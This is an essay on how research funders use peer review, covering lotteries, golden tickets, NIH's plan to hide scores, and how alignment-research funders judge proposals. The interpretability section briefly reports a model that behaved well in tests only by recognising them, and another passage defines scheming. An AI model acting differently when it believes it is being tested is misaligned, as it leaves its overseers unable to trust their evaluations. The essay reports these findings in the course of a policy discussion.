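In 2016 Fang and Casadevall, two of the sceptics who re-analysed the NIH grants, proposed a "modified lottery". Reviewers would decide which applications deserve money, then a random draw would choose among those. They argued from the evidence that scores between 3 and 20 separate proposals only weakly. If panels can't rank proposals within that range, funding them in order of score is already partly a lottery, but one that reviewers' tastes and applicants' reputations can influence. An open draw would give every proposal in the pool the same chance.

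That would help unconventional work only if reviewers rated it highly enough to enter the pool. A novel proposal they placed at the 15th percentile could then win against one at the 5th.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a lottery for one of its schemes, after reviewers have screened the applications. According to Wang, applicants to the scheme favoured the lottery by roughly two to one. A wider survey found that scientists generally reject a pure lottery but accept one that follows peer review. Neither survey can show whether a lottery leads to better research.

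Heyard and colleagues (2022) designed a narrower version for the Swiss National Science Foundation, using a statistical model to estimate each proposal's rank and its uncertainty. Suppose the funder can pay for 30 of 100 proposals. The model might place one proposal between 5th and 18th, a second between 22nd and 41st, and a third between 45th and 70th. The funder would pay for the first, reject the third, and enter the second in a draw with every other proposal whose range includes 30th place. If reviewers agreed more closely, the ranges would shrink and fewer proposals would enter the draw.

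The main objection to any lottery is that it discards weak but real information from the scores. How much it discards depends on how far down the ranking the draw extends. Suppose a funder can fund 12 of every 100 proposals, and citations fall by 9.6 for each percentile point, as they did in Fang and colleagues' own analysis.

| Rule | Average percentile of funded proposals | Citations lost per grant, compared with strict ranking |
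|---|---|---|
| Fund everything from 0 to 12 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Fund 0 to 10, draw between 10 and 14 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Fund 0 to 8, draw between 8 and 16 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Draw for every award between 0 and 20 | 10.0 | 38 |

The average grant in the *Science* study drew 291 citations, so a narrow draw loses almost no citations, while a broad one loses about 13%. The difference is probably larger in practice, because Li and Agha found the steepest declines in citations and hit publications among the very best scores, and only a broad draw includes proposals with those scores. The objection is therefore much stronger against a lottery for the whole top 20% than against the Swiss design.

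A draw also produces unusually good evidence because its winners and losers differ only by chance, so the funder can attribute any later gap between the two groups to the grant itself. Since scores don't affect who wins within the pool, the funder could also test whether winners with better scores go on to do better, without the hand-picking by staff that makes the NIH data hard to interpret.

### Is disagreement a good sign?

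A lottery treats all the proposals in the pool alike, but reviewers may have reacted to them very differently. For example, two proposals scored out of 10, where 10 is best, could both average 5, one with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 and the other with four 5s. Carson and colleagues argue that simple averages work against novel ideas, which suggests that a funder hoping for a breakthrough should look more closely at the first proposal.

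Statistical theory gives no general reason to favor a proposal because one reviewer rated it much more highly than the others did. If each score is the proposal's merit plus a random error, and every reviewer's errors follow the same bell curve, then the average contains all the information the scores provide about merit, and the enthusiast's score just includes a large error. The split between reviewers matters only if the enthusiast knows more than the others, or if reviewers tend to split over projects with a wider range of possible results.

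In an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), 605 experienced reviewers evaluated mock review statements, and their scores varied more when the statements described higher risk. But Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed about as much over novel journal manuscripts as over conventional ones. Disagreement may therefore be a better sign of risk than of novelty.

It is unclear whether projects that divide reviewers turn out better. Barnett and colleagues (2018) found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations among 227 funded grants, whether they measured disagreement by the standard deviation or the range of scores. But they acknowledged that a proposal with one enthusiast and several doubters would probably not have been funded. The sample therefore probably lacked many of the proposals most relevant to the question. Xie and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem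 by studying papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They found that papers with less consistent reviews drew more citations, even among rejected papers.

At the US Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds energy technology, programme directors, rather than a panel, choose which proposals to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers and those that reviewers called creative. According to Wang, the resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

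This is encouraging for programme officers, though early milestones may not predict whether an energy project eventually succeeds. The study also didn't compare the directors' choices with the same number of awards chosen by another rule. NIH staff seem to have chosen well too, on the rare occasions when they funded a proposal with a score worse than 50. But someone who funds one such proposal among hundreds can wait for an outstanding case, and choosing every award is much harder.

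### What one reviewer's enthusiasm is worth

A golden ticket lets a reviewer, instead of an officer, overrule the average score. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for a single proposal. NSF proposes trials of the idea in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. Reviewers would often have a use for such a ticket. In four sections of a Swiss competition, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals (22%) received at least one reviewer's vote above the funding boundary.

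Neither funder has shown that the tickets select better research. The published study of Villum's programme used interviews and surveys of grantees about how they saw risk, and NSF's plan came with no evaluation of outcomes. Wang therefore used the 10,625 rejected ICLR papers to test the reasoning behind the tickets.

Wang imagined that the conference could accept up to 10% more papers each year than it had. Wang tried choosing the extra papers by average score, by lottery, and by lone support, measured as the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores. Because that gap tends to vary with the average score and the number of reviewers, Wang first adjusted for both statistically.

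The other two rules were to take the papers with the highest single score or those with the widest disagreement. Disagreement can come from a lone critic as well as a lone supporter. Scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2 vary exactly as much as scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4.

Wang measured a paper's success by its citation percentile over two years among submissions from the same year. Here 100 is the best result, unlike in NIH percentile scores. The table compares each rule with a random draw from the rejected papers when the number of extra places was 10% of the number of accepted papers.

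| Rule for filling the extra places | Difference from a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | +4.1 to +8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | +3.6 to +8.5 |
| Widest disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to +4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to +1.0 |

Papers with the highest averages ended up 7.75 points above those with the strongest support from a single reviewer (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). That lead grew to as much as 12 points when Wang used only older papers or counted citations over a longer period. Choosing papers by a single reviewer's support did about as well as the lottery, and the data ruled out an average difference of more than five points in either direction. They could not rule out a difference that large when there were only half as many extra places.

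The highest single score did well mainly because papers with one very high score also tend to have good averages. Once Wang adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers, the highest score's advantage disappeared (−1.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +1.2). Wang also paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same average and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. Among the 698 pairs with known citations, the difference was 0.2 points. Both results fit the simple model, in which an unusually high score is mostly error.

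Wang's results weaken the theory behind golden tickets more than the case for using them. A reviewer with only one ticket may use it for reasons that the scores don't capture. She could also use it on a paper that her colleagues liked fairly well. The highest-single-score rule may be closer to that behaviour, and it trailed the average by only one point. Real tickets might therefore beat a lottery, but a funder that already has the scores could probably do as well by funding the next proposals on the list.

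The test's results also apply to grants only in a limited way. A lone supporter of a proposal may correctly predict that an experiment will work, whereas a finished paper already reports whether it did. The lottery also drew from every rejected paper, including the worst, while most funders draw only from proposals that have passed a quality threshold. Choosing by average score would have beaten that kind of lottery by less.

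The highest-average rule still beats the lottery under several assumptions about the three in ten papers whose citations Wang could not verify. Its lead would be 9.9 points if all those papers had finished at the bottom of their year, and 5.1 points if they had matched the typical rejected paper. Without any assumption about those papers, though, lone support could have done anywhere from 31 points worse than the lottery to 30 points better.

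The most important limit, which Wang acknowledges, is that an analysis of average percentiles can't detect breakthroughs, the reason for having golden tickets. Suppose one rule selects 100 papers that all reach the 60th percentile. Another selects 98 papers at the 50th percentile and two that become the most cited of their year, close to the 100th. The second rule averages only about 51, even if those two papers transform the field.

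A funder that wants breakthroughs may do better by changing what happens after the award. In Wang's reading of the literature, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over many years. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied that scheme in 2011. It did not depend on a new way of scoring proposals.

### NIH's plan to withhold the scores

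NIH is moving away from funding proposals strictly by rank and towards letting its staff choose, while also making far fewer awards. Applications for all its research project grants rose by 12.9% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, while new and renewed awards fell by 20.5%. The success rate dropped from 18.5% to 13.0%, according to NIH.

Part of the drop comes from a change in how the agency pays for grants. From June 2025, institutes had to spend half of their remaining money for competing project grants on awards funded in full at the start (NIH, 2026). A five-year grant funded this way takes its whole cost from the current year's budget instead of about a fifth, leaving less for other applicants.

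Official paylines have largely disappeared. The National Cancer Institute withdrew its interim R01 payline for fiscal year 2025 and never set a final one, according to its *Number of RPG Awards*. DrugMonkey (2026), an NIH reviewer, writes in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that NIH as a whole funded nearly every proposal down to about the 4th percentile in fiscal year 2025, compared with about the 9th in earlier years. Many proposals with single-digit percentiles went unfunded.

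On 14 August 2026, NIH proposed to stop reporting final scores and percentiles (notice NOT-OD-26-088). Panels would still vote, and NIH would still calculate each score, but only to sort proposals into categories. The top 25% would be "most competitive", the next 25% "competitive", and the rest "not discussed". Applicants, programme staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would see the category but not the score. They would still receive the written critiques, the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria, and a summary of any panel discussion.

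The notice describes scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability" and argues that people have given them too much weight. It also argues that without a final score, staff could make fuller use of their expertise, the critiques would receive more attention, and NIH's practice would match that of NSF and the US Departments of Energy and Agriculture.

The first reason is sound, but it doesn't justify the categories. Proposals at the 25th and 26th percentiles would receive different labels, although scores aren't precise enough to separate them. Proposals at the 1st and 25th percentiles would receive the same label, even though the better-scored one would draw about 230 more citations on average if Fang and colleagues' slope continued that far.

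If NIH funded 13% of proposals, all from the top category and in strict score order, their average percentile would be 6.5. If staff instead chose within the category without regard to merit, it would be 12.5, and grants would draw about 58 fewer citations each, a fifth of the average in the *Science* study. The real loss should be smaller, because staff would still have the critiques and might see promise that the panel missed. The size of the loss depends on how well staff choose, and the evidence from ARPA-E only weakly supports letting them make nearly every decision.

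The biologists' organisation AIBS (2026) objected that the final score is the only output that reflects every panel member's vote after discussion. It argued that imperfect information is far more useful than none. The Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2026) conceded that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but said they can still separate one near the top from one near the bottom. It also complained that NIH had not named the members of the working group behind the plan or disclosed the literature and data the group used.

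Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, warned that staff might rank the proposals anyway, building undocumented "shadow rankings" from the critiques. He wants NIH instead to publish the scores of all applications, funded or not, which would also give researchers some of the data they lack on rejected proposals.

Others worry about who will use the extra discretion. Before the August proposal, NIH's director had issued guidelines that reduced the role of review scores. A dozen current and former officials told KFF Health News (*Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power*) that downgrading peer review could let political appointees block grants that would normally win funding and pay for weaker ones they prefer. A visible score doesn't prevent this, but it makes departures from the panel's ranking easier to spot.

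NIH's leaders deny that they are downgrading review. According to NIH's (2026) summary of a webinar on its funding strategy, deputy director Jon Lorsch argued that the strategy makes reviewers' input more valuable. Other officials said that scientific merit remains the main consideration, alongside factors such as public health needs, career stage and the geographic spread of funding. Those are legitimate aims for a public agency, and citation counts cannot show whether staff are right to give up some expected impact to pursue them.

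Part of the change may already have happened. DrugMonkey looked up the results of a panel on which he had served and found few funded grants, and he doubted that some of those had scored very well. He had never seen the final scores, so this is only an impression. He also expects reviewers to adapt. They used the overall score to tell staff to fund a proposal, and without it they may fill their critiques with phrases that they think will please the staff. The critiques would then be less useful just as NIH began to rely on them more.

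AIBS and the Open Research Funders Group (ORFG, 2026) both asked NIH to run a pilot before making the change across the agency. ORFG also suggested reporting the uncertainty in each score and experimenting with partial lotteries, which would address NIH's complaint about false precision more directly than hiding the scores. If staff at a few institutes chose grants using the critiques but without seeing the scores, and NIH kept the scores on file, researchers could later test how well the scores predicted results across the top quarter of proposals.

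The comment period closed on 13 October 2026. In the notice, NIH promised a public analysis of the responses and said it might use them in future policy. By early December, the agency had not announced a decision.

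## How do funders of alignment research judge proposals, and has anyone checked their judgments?

Many grants in alignment research depend on the judgment of one or two people, so NIH's plan to let staff choose grants without seeing a panel's final score would not be unusual there. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied on a few managers, most of whom mainly did other work in the field. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it has made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it. Open Philanthropy, a much larger philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving, leaves decisions to its staff. Manifund, an online platform, gives researchers and other experts budgets to hand out as they see fit.

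The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to conventional peer review. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and public bodies. The programme has closed to applicants, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

### What applicants have to write

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research first wrote 300 words. If staff were interested, they asked for a research plan, timeline and budget. For small grants, staff expected to decide based on those documents and a short video call.

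Open Philanthropy had largely written a theory of impact for applicants. It listed 21 research areas and warned that AI systems about as capable as people might develop goals of their own, and that today's safety methods might fail once AI far surpasses people. Staff could ask applicants to explain how their projects related to these dangers.

Open Philanthropy set a "high bar" for entirely new approaches to aligning superhuman AI, and applicants had to explain how theirs would deal with scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. It also acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew. This caution may be justified, but it can discourage unfamiliar work before anyone writes a proposal, and a study of review scores would miss that effect.

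AISI also began with a short expression of interest, which included the applicant's relevant publications. Shortlisted applicants then added a project plan and detailed costs, and an AISI sponsor typically spent about three weeks helping them improve the proposal, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says its team also helped applicants sharpen their "theory of change" (also called a theory of impact). This help may improve a project, but it makes the written justification weaker evidence of how well the applicant understood the problem on their own.

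Lightcone Commons, a new platform that has taken over many of LTFF's pending applications, asks for less. Its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and then for practical details. Applicants can structure most of this as they like, and there is no required section on a theory of impact.

### Who decides, and how much the applicant's record counts

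AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It rejected about seven in eight applicants based only on the short form, which its sponsors judged. It had planned to announce those results within a week of the deadline. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel so that they would not champion proposals they had helped to improve.

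A proposal had to pass all five of AISI's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to do the work. This rule can reject strong proposals when reviewers are unreliable. If a strong proposal had a 90% chance of passing each criterion, and the five verdicts were independent, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. Real verdicts tend to be correlated, so its chances would be better than that. ARIA, a UK government research agency in AISI's coalition, instead expects proposals to its Safeguarded AI programme to have distinct strengths and weaknesses, and a programme director chooses among them with advice from expert reviewers.

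Manifund's experts, whom it calls regrantors, can fund a project without anyone else's agreement. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 of them have made 331 grants, averaging about $15,000. But they often support the same projects. Of the eight projects that received the most money in the latest cycle, seven had at least two backers.

The regrantors' published reasons are often about people. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to a new AI safety group in Sydney, relied heavily on his colleagues' opinions and praised the competence of one of its members. Neel Nanda discussed a theory of impact when he gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, but he already admired the group's work and had asked it to apply.

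At LTFF, a researcher's good record could outweigh doubts about the plan. In 2023 Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, explained a $220,000 grant to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. Habryka disagreed strongly with the direction of Turner's research, but thought the fund's grants to him were probably among its best in recent years. He considered the work high-quality and thought it had produced more insight than he expected from an approach he had thought fruitless. For a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, Habryka relied mainly on references and her contributions to online discussions, because he had engaged little with her main line of research.

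Funders who choose grants this way are mostly judging the applicant. If the grants succeed, their success is evidence that good researchers tend to keep doing good work, but it does not show that the written proposal added any value.

LTFF was also much less selective than NIH. From January 2022 to April 2023, it funded 50.0% of the applications it evaluated, or 37.4% counting those it desk-rejected without a full evaluation. NIH's rate for R01s and close equivalents was 21.6% in fiscal year 2023, and AISI's was below 8%. LTFF's rate depended on its income as well as on the quality of the applications. When money became scarcer at the end of 2022, the managers raised their standard, and 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new one.

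According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, LTFF's managers did not want to pass its name on to a new team, mainly because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people.

### What happened to 23 early grants

One public check on that judgment is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere looked at two rounds of grants at least two years after the fund had made them. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people in the field often post their work. He then judged whether each project had done as well as expected. He excluded five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, leaving 23 worth $803,650.

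| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, but his own figures give a rate of 48% by number of grants and 41% by money. The true rate could be higher, because he found very little about six of the grants. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74% of grants. When he followed up on some grantees, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

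The ratings also depend on what Sempere thought the fund had expected. He had read its published reasons for each grant, but not the applications. One grant paid $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's average audience grew from about 20,000 to 107,000 views per video, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he noted that it was still uncertain whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors. He rated another grant, for a community centre in Moscow, largely on its organiser's account. Neither grant was for research, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to how well LTFF chose alignment projects.

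Sempere judged that grantees with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This supports the weight that funders give to an applicant's record, but his method may exaggerate the difference, because established people are easier to find online.

In the discussion, a reader pointed out that a success rate means little unless people know what counted as a success and how other funders compare. Sempere had kept most of his individual ratings private to avoid hurting grantees, so readers could not check them. He said the researchers who did less well seemed to have had less well-defined plans, but added that he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed.

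Even an accurate count of successes would not show whether LTFF chose well. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few great successes to make up for them. A high failure rate could therefore come from sensible risks or from bad choices. Telling which would require knowing how large the successes were and what the rejected applicants went on to achieve.

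One of LTFF's managers later replied to a critic who said that many grantees, including independent researchers, had little to show for their money. The manager agreed that the fund needed more public evaluation, and wrote that it had commissioned some but had been unhappy with the results. The manager also offered to compare the critic's cases with the fund's internal progress reports, which might also have filled some of the gaps in Sempere's review.

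### How well funders' forecasts came true

Open Philanthropy has checked its staff's judgment by tracking the predictions they can add when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 such predictions across all the causes Open Philanthropy supports, from vaccines to animal welfare. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

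Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217.

Their forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. The exception was events they thought more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these.

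The forecasts were less good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Prieto measured this ability, called resolution, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The forecasts therefore explained about 15% of the variation in outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4.

That is higher than the plausible correlation of about 0.2 between NIH scores and citations, but the two are not comparable. Staff could predict well by knowing that grantees usually hire people on time and seldom change national policy, even if they could not tell which of two grantees would do better. Some of the predictions were about Open Philanthropy's own behaviour, such as whether it would want to renew the grant.

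Staff also usually scored their own predictions, and 45% of the predictions that had come due had not been scored as true or false. Because the predictions appear in the document that recommends the grant, staff may be tempted to sound confident. On the other hand, staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes, so they might do better with more time.

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, did a similar exercise. It made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023, scored the 198 that had resolved, and considered the result reasonable. Like Open Philanthropy's exercise, this tested predictions about particular events, not whether the funder had chosen the best proposals.

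### What a funder would have to record

None of these checks links reviewers' scores of alignment proposals to what the projects later achieved, and the funders mention no public dataset that does when they describe their procedures. LTFF had some of the data needed to make that link, since its managers gave applications numerical ratings and kept progress reports.

To create such a dataset, a funder would have to save the exact text the reviewers read and the score each reviewer gave before they conferred. AISI's applicants revise their proposals between stages, and applicants to Lightcone Commons can edit theirs after submitting them, so a later copy may not be what the reviewers judged. The funder would also need to record its reasons whenever it departed from the scores, and each applicant's earlier work, to measure how much the scores add to what that work already predicts.

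Several years later, people who had not seen the scores would rate the results. AISI requires a final report from each project it funds, which would help the raters, but the ratings should also cover rejected projects that went ahead with other money. Such projects may be easier to find in alignment research than in biomedicine because some funders share applications. For example, LTFF passed almost all of its applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission.

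The number of projects a funder needs to test whether its scores predict results depends on how much of the range of scores those projects cover. Suppose scores and results are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.2 across all applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, the funder would need results from about 190 projects drawn from the whole range of scores, about 520 if it could follow only the better-scored half, or about 1,000 if it could follow only the top 13%.

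AISI's 60 projects are too few to test whether review scores predict impact. Even if the correlation between scores and later impact among those projects were still 0.2, AISI would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. LTFF's 820 grants might be enough, but they range from mathematics to online videos, and it would be hard to rate such different results on one scale.

Lightcone Commons may be better placed to collect this evidence. Several evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Because funders can trust different evaluators, some projects that one evaluator ranked low may still be funded, and researchers could then see how they turned out. Researchers could also check how often evaluators agree when they rank the same projects.

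Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* offers funders evaluators "with strong track records", and the platform has already decided its first round of grants. If the platform keeps every ranking and follows the projects for several years, funders could choose evaluators by how well their earlier rankings predicted results.

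## Does the evidence count against asking alignment researchers to justify their projects in writing?

Most funders of alignment research ask applicants to explain how their projects would help. A sceptic could turn the findings on grant review against this practice in four steps:

1. Experts' scores of written proposals predict a project's impact only weakly.
2. A theory of impact is a written proposal that experts judge.
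3. Funders who choose alignment projects by their theories of impact will therefore choose poorly, and may turn away novel work in particular.
4. Funders should therefore stop asking for them.

Good evidence supports the argument's opening claim, at least for single proposals in biomedicine. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions that the grant studies did not test. The argument also depends on weak forecasts being useless, but they are often useful.

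### What researchers and funders say

Alignment researchers argued about this in December 2025, after an interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed how it chooses projects. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now look for problems whose solutions would help advanced AI go well, and test their progress on a "proxy task", a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

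The main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but only because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A researcher could have written a convincing theory of impact for that project before starting it.

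Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied that this way of thinking steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He wrote, in what he called a provocative version of the claim, that for the most important breakthroughs "it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before they had thought of their theories, predicting how those theories would change the world.

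*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case using Galileo. The Venetian senate valued his telescope because it could spot distant ships, but he then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post.

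A funder could ask every applicant for a written justification and still accept one for basic research that doesn't include a theory of impact. Galileo, for example, could have written a good justification by explaining that the telescope might help settle whether the Earth orbits the Sun, even though he could not have said how Jupiter's moons would benefit Venice.

Newton, Darwin and Galileo are also famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah quotes a researcher who said most of his best work came from ideas that others had called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias.

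*Grant applications and grand narratives* makes a more practical complaint. Its author had applied to LTFF, Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and disliked being asked for a project's "path to impact". In the author's view, the question seemed to call for a grand story about reducing existential risk, even for a project as narrow as giving nutrition tests to vegans. Long stories are also less likely to come true. If a theory of impact has five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has only a 33% chance. Reviewers who reward the grandest outcome may therefore favour the least reliable forecast. A funder could avoid some of this problem by asking what the project will produce and who would use it next.

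Others defended asking about impact. Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, noted that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that alignment researchers now worry about. He hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because work that ignores strategy can do harm. On this view, a written justification is partly a safety check, and a funder might want one even if the funder can't predict which projects will succeed.

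Some funders already don't strictly require a theory of impact. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it will still fund sufficiently promising projects when "the theory of change is less direct". LTFF said it was very willing to fund "weird things" that its grantmakers believed in. In such cases the grantmaker may supply part of the argument that the applicant left out.

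### Weak scores do not isolate the written case

NIH reviewers did not score theories of impact. Their overall scores mix judgments of the research plan, the applicant's record and the resources available.

A weak correlation between overall review scores and impact doesn't show whether a funder should read the written case closely or skip it. Suppose a score is an equal mix of three unrelated judgments: how convincing the written case is, how strong the applicant's record is, and how much the topic appeals to the reviewer's taste. If only the written case predicts impact, with a correlation of 0.3, the overall score's correlation with impact is 0.3 ÷ √3, or 0.17. It is also 0.17 if only the applicant's record predicts impact, again with a correlation of 0.3.

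Li and Agha came closest to separating the applicant's record from the rest of the application. Most of the link between scores and citations remained after they controlled for the record, so reviewers probably learned something from the other material. The Dutch experiment gives less reason for confidence in long texts, since panellists agreed almost as often without them.

The most discouraging evidence about theories of impact concerns significance, the NIH criterion most like them. Forscher and colleagues estimated that it takes 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. That implies a reliability of about 0.05 for one reviewer's score and about 0.14 for an average of three. Even if impact could be measured perfectly, that three-reviewer average could not correlate with it above about 0.37. All the proposals in the study had eventually won funding, though, so reviewers might agree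 more about a wider mix.

Dropping the written justification might not help novel work either. The Swiss and European studies found a penalty for applicants whose *earlier papers* were novel, and a funder that relied on CVs instead could still penalize them.

Ngo's objection is different because it concerns which projects people attempt. If researchers abandon an idea because they can't explain its benefits, no reviewer ever scores it, so the loss won't show up in studies of scores. The survey of Fast Grants recipients suggests that funders' demands change what scientists work on, but its questions did not cover theories of impact.

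### Research taste has not passed the same test

A funder that ignores written justifications needs another basis for choosing projects. It might use applicants' records, or trust the research taste of applicants and grantmakers. None of the studies described so far tested whether researchers rated in advance as having better taste went on to produce better projects. The closest evidence comes from researchers who ranked their own papers at ICML, but they were judging finished work.

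Olah explains that research taste is hard to develop because finding out whether an idea is good can take months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback a year. As a substitute, he suggests that they list their ideas and ask a mentor to rate each one from 1 to 10. This is a small version of grant review, with one reviewer and a very short proposal. Olah describes such feedback as noisy, and a mentor's ratings could have the same faults as a panel's.

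It takes many grants to tell who has good taste in projects. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made about 15 grants each. Suppose that one project in ten succeeds and that no regrantor has any skill at picking them. About four of the 22 would still have at least three successes, which is double the average rate or better. A funder that put those four in charge because of their records would be selecting them for luck.

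If weak evidence is a reason to distrust theories of impact, it is also a reason to distrust research taste, the obvious replacement. The evidence doesn't show that taste is imaginary, or that it predicts impact worse than a written case does.

### What writing is for besides ranking

Researchers also write justifications to find their own mistakes. Preetum Nakkiran, whose advice Olah quotes, recommends that researchers write a few pages before committing more than a month to a project, explaining why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what they expect to find. They then ask others for feedback while the plan is still easy to change.

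Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They often judged progress by how accurately a small number of parts could reproduce the original activity, but they could not say what a given improvement in accuracy would allow anyone to do. They later concluded that they had made significant tactical errors. They learned more from testing specific predictions, which mostly turned out to be false. One was that a classifier built from these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data. A written plan that tied the accuracy measure to a use might have exposed the problem sooner, though that is easy to see in hindsight.

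Writing down a justification also lets critics challenge it. Nanda had published a list of theories of impact for interpretability, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* later went through it item by item. For example, it disputed the theory that interpretability would help predict future systems, arguing that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact. Because both sides wrote down their reasoning, readers can judge that objection for themselves, which they could not do with a grantmaker's private feeling that a project was promising.

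Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that problems obscure to company leaders and policymakers are probably also obscure to researchers and funders, and so get neglected. This is a reason to worry about relying on arguments that funders find easy to follow. One commenter suspected that many such problems are neglected for good reason and asked for concrete examples. Dai later published a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years.

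Dai's own remedy is to make these problems easier to understand, which he considers almost as valuable as solving them. That usually involves writing. Funders would miss the problems that concern him if they rejected every hard-to-follow proposal, but they would do little to make those problems clearer if they never asked for an explanation. They could instead pay someone for a few months to work out the explanation.

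Finally, donors and taxpayers need some record of what their money was for. Published justifications would have let Sempere compare the results of LTFF's early grants with the applicants' own plans. Researchers could also use saved justifications to test how well theories of impact predict success, but only if funders keep collecting them.

Funders don't have to rank projects by their written cases to produce these benefits, but someone has to read the text, respond to it and keep it. An applicant who spends a week on a theory of impact and receives a one-line rejection may gain very little.

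### What a weak forecast is worth

If the average value of a project rises in a straight line with its score, the expected gain from choosing by score is

expected gain per project = r × i × σ

Here r is the correlation between scores and project value, and σ is the standard deviation of project value. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen projects' average score lies above the average for all applicants. The gain is relative to choosing at random.

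If scores follow a bell curve, i is about 1.75 when a funder accepts the top 10% and about 0.80 when it accepts the top half. The table gives the expected gain per funded project, in standard deviations of project value.

| Correlation between scores and value | Fund the top 10% | Fund the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

When review scores are equally accurate, a funder that accepts a smaller share of applications gains more per grant by using them. Choosing by score would therefore gain less per grant for LTFF, which funded about half of the applications it evaluated, than for AISI, which funded fewer than 8%.

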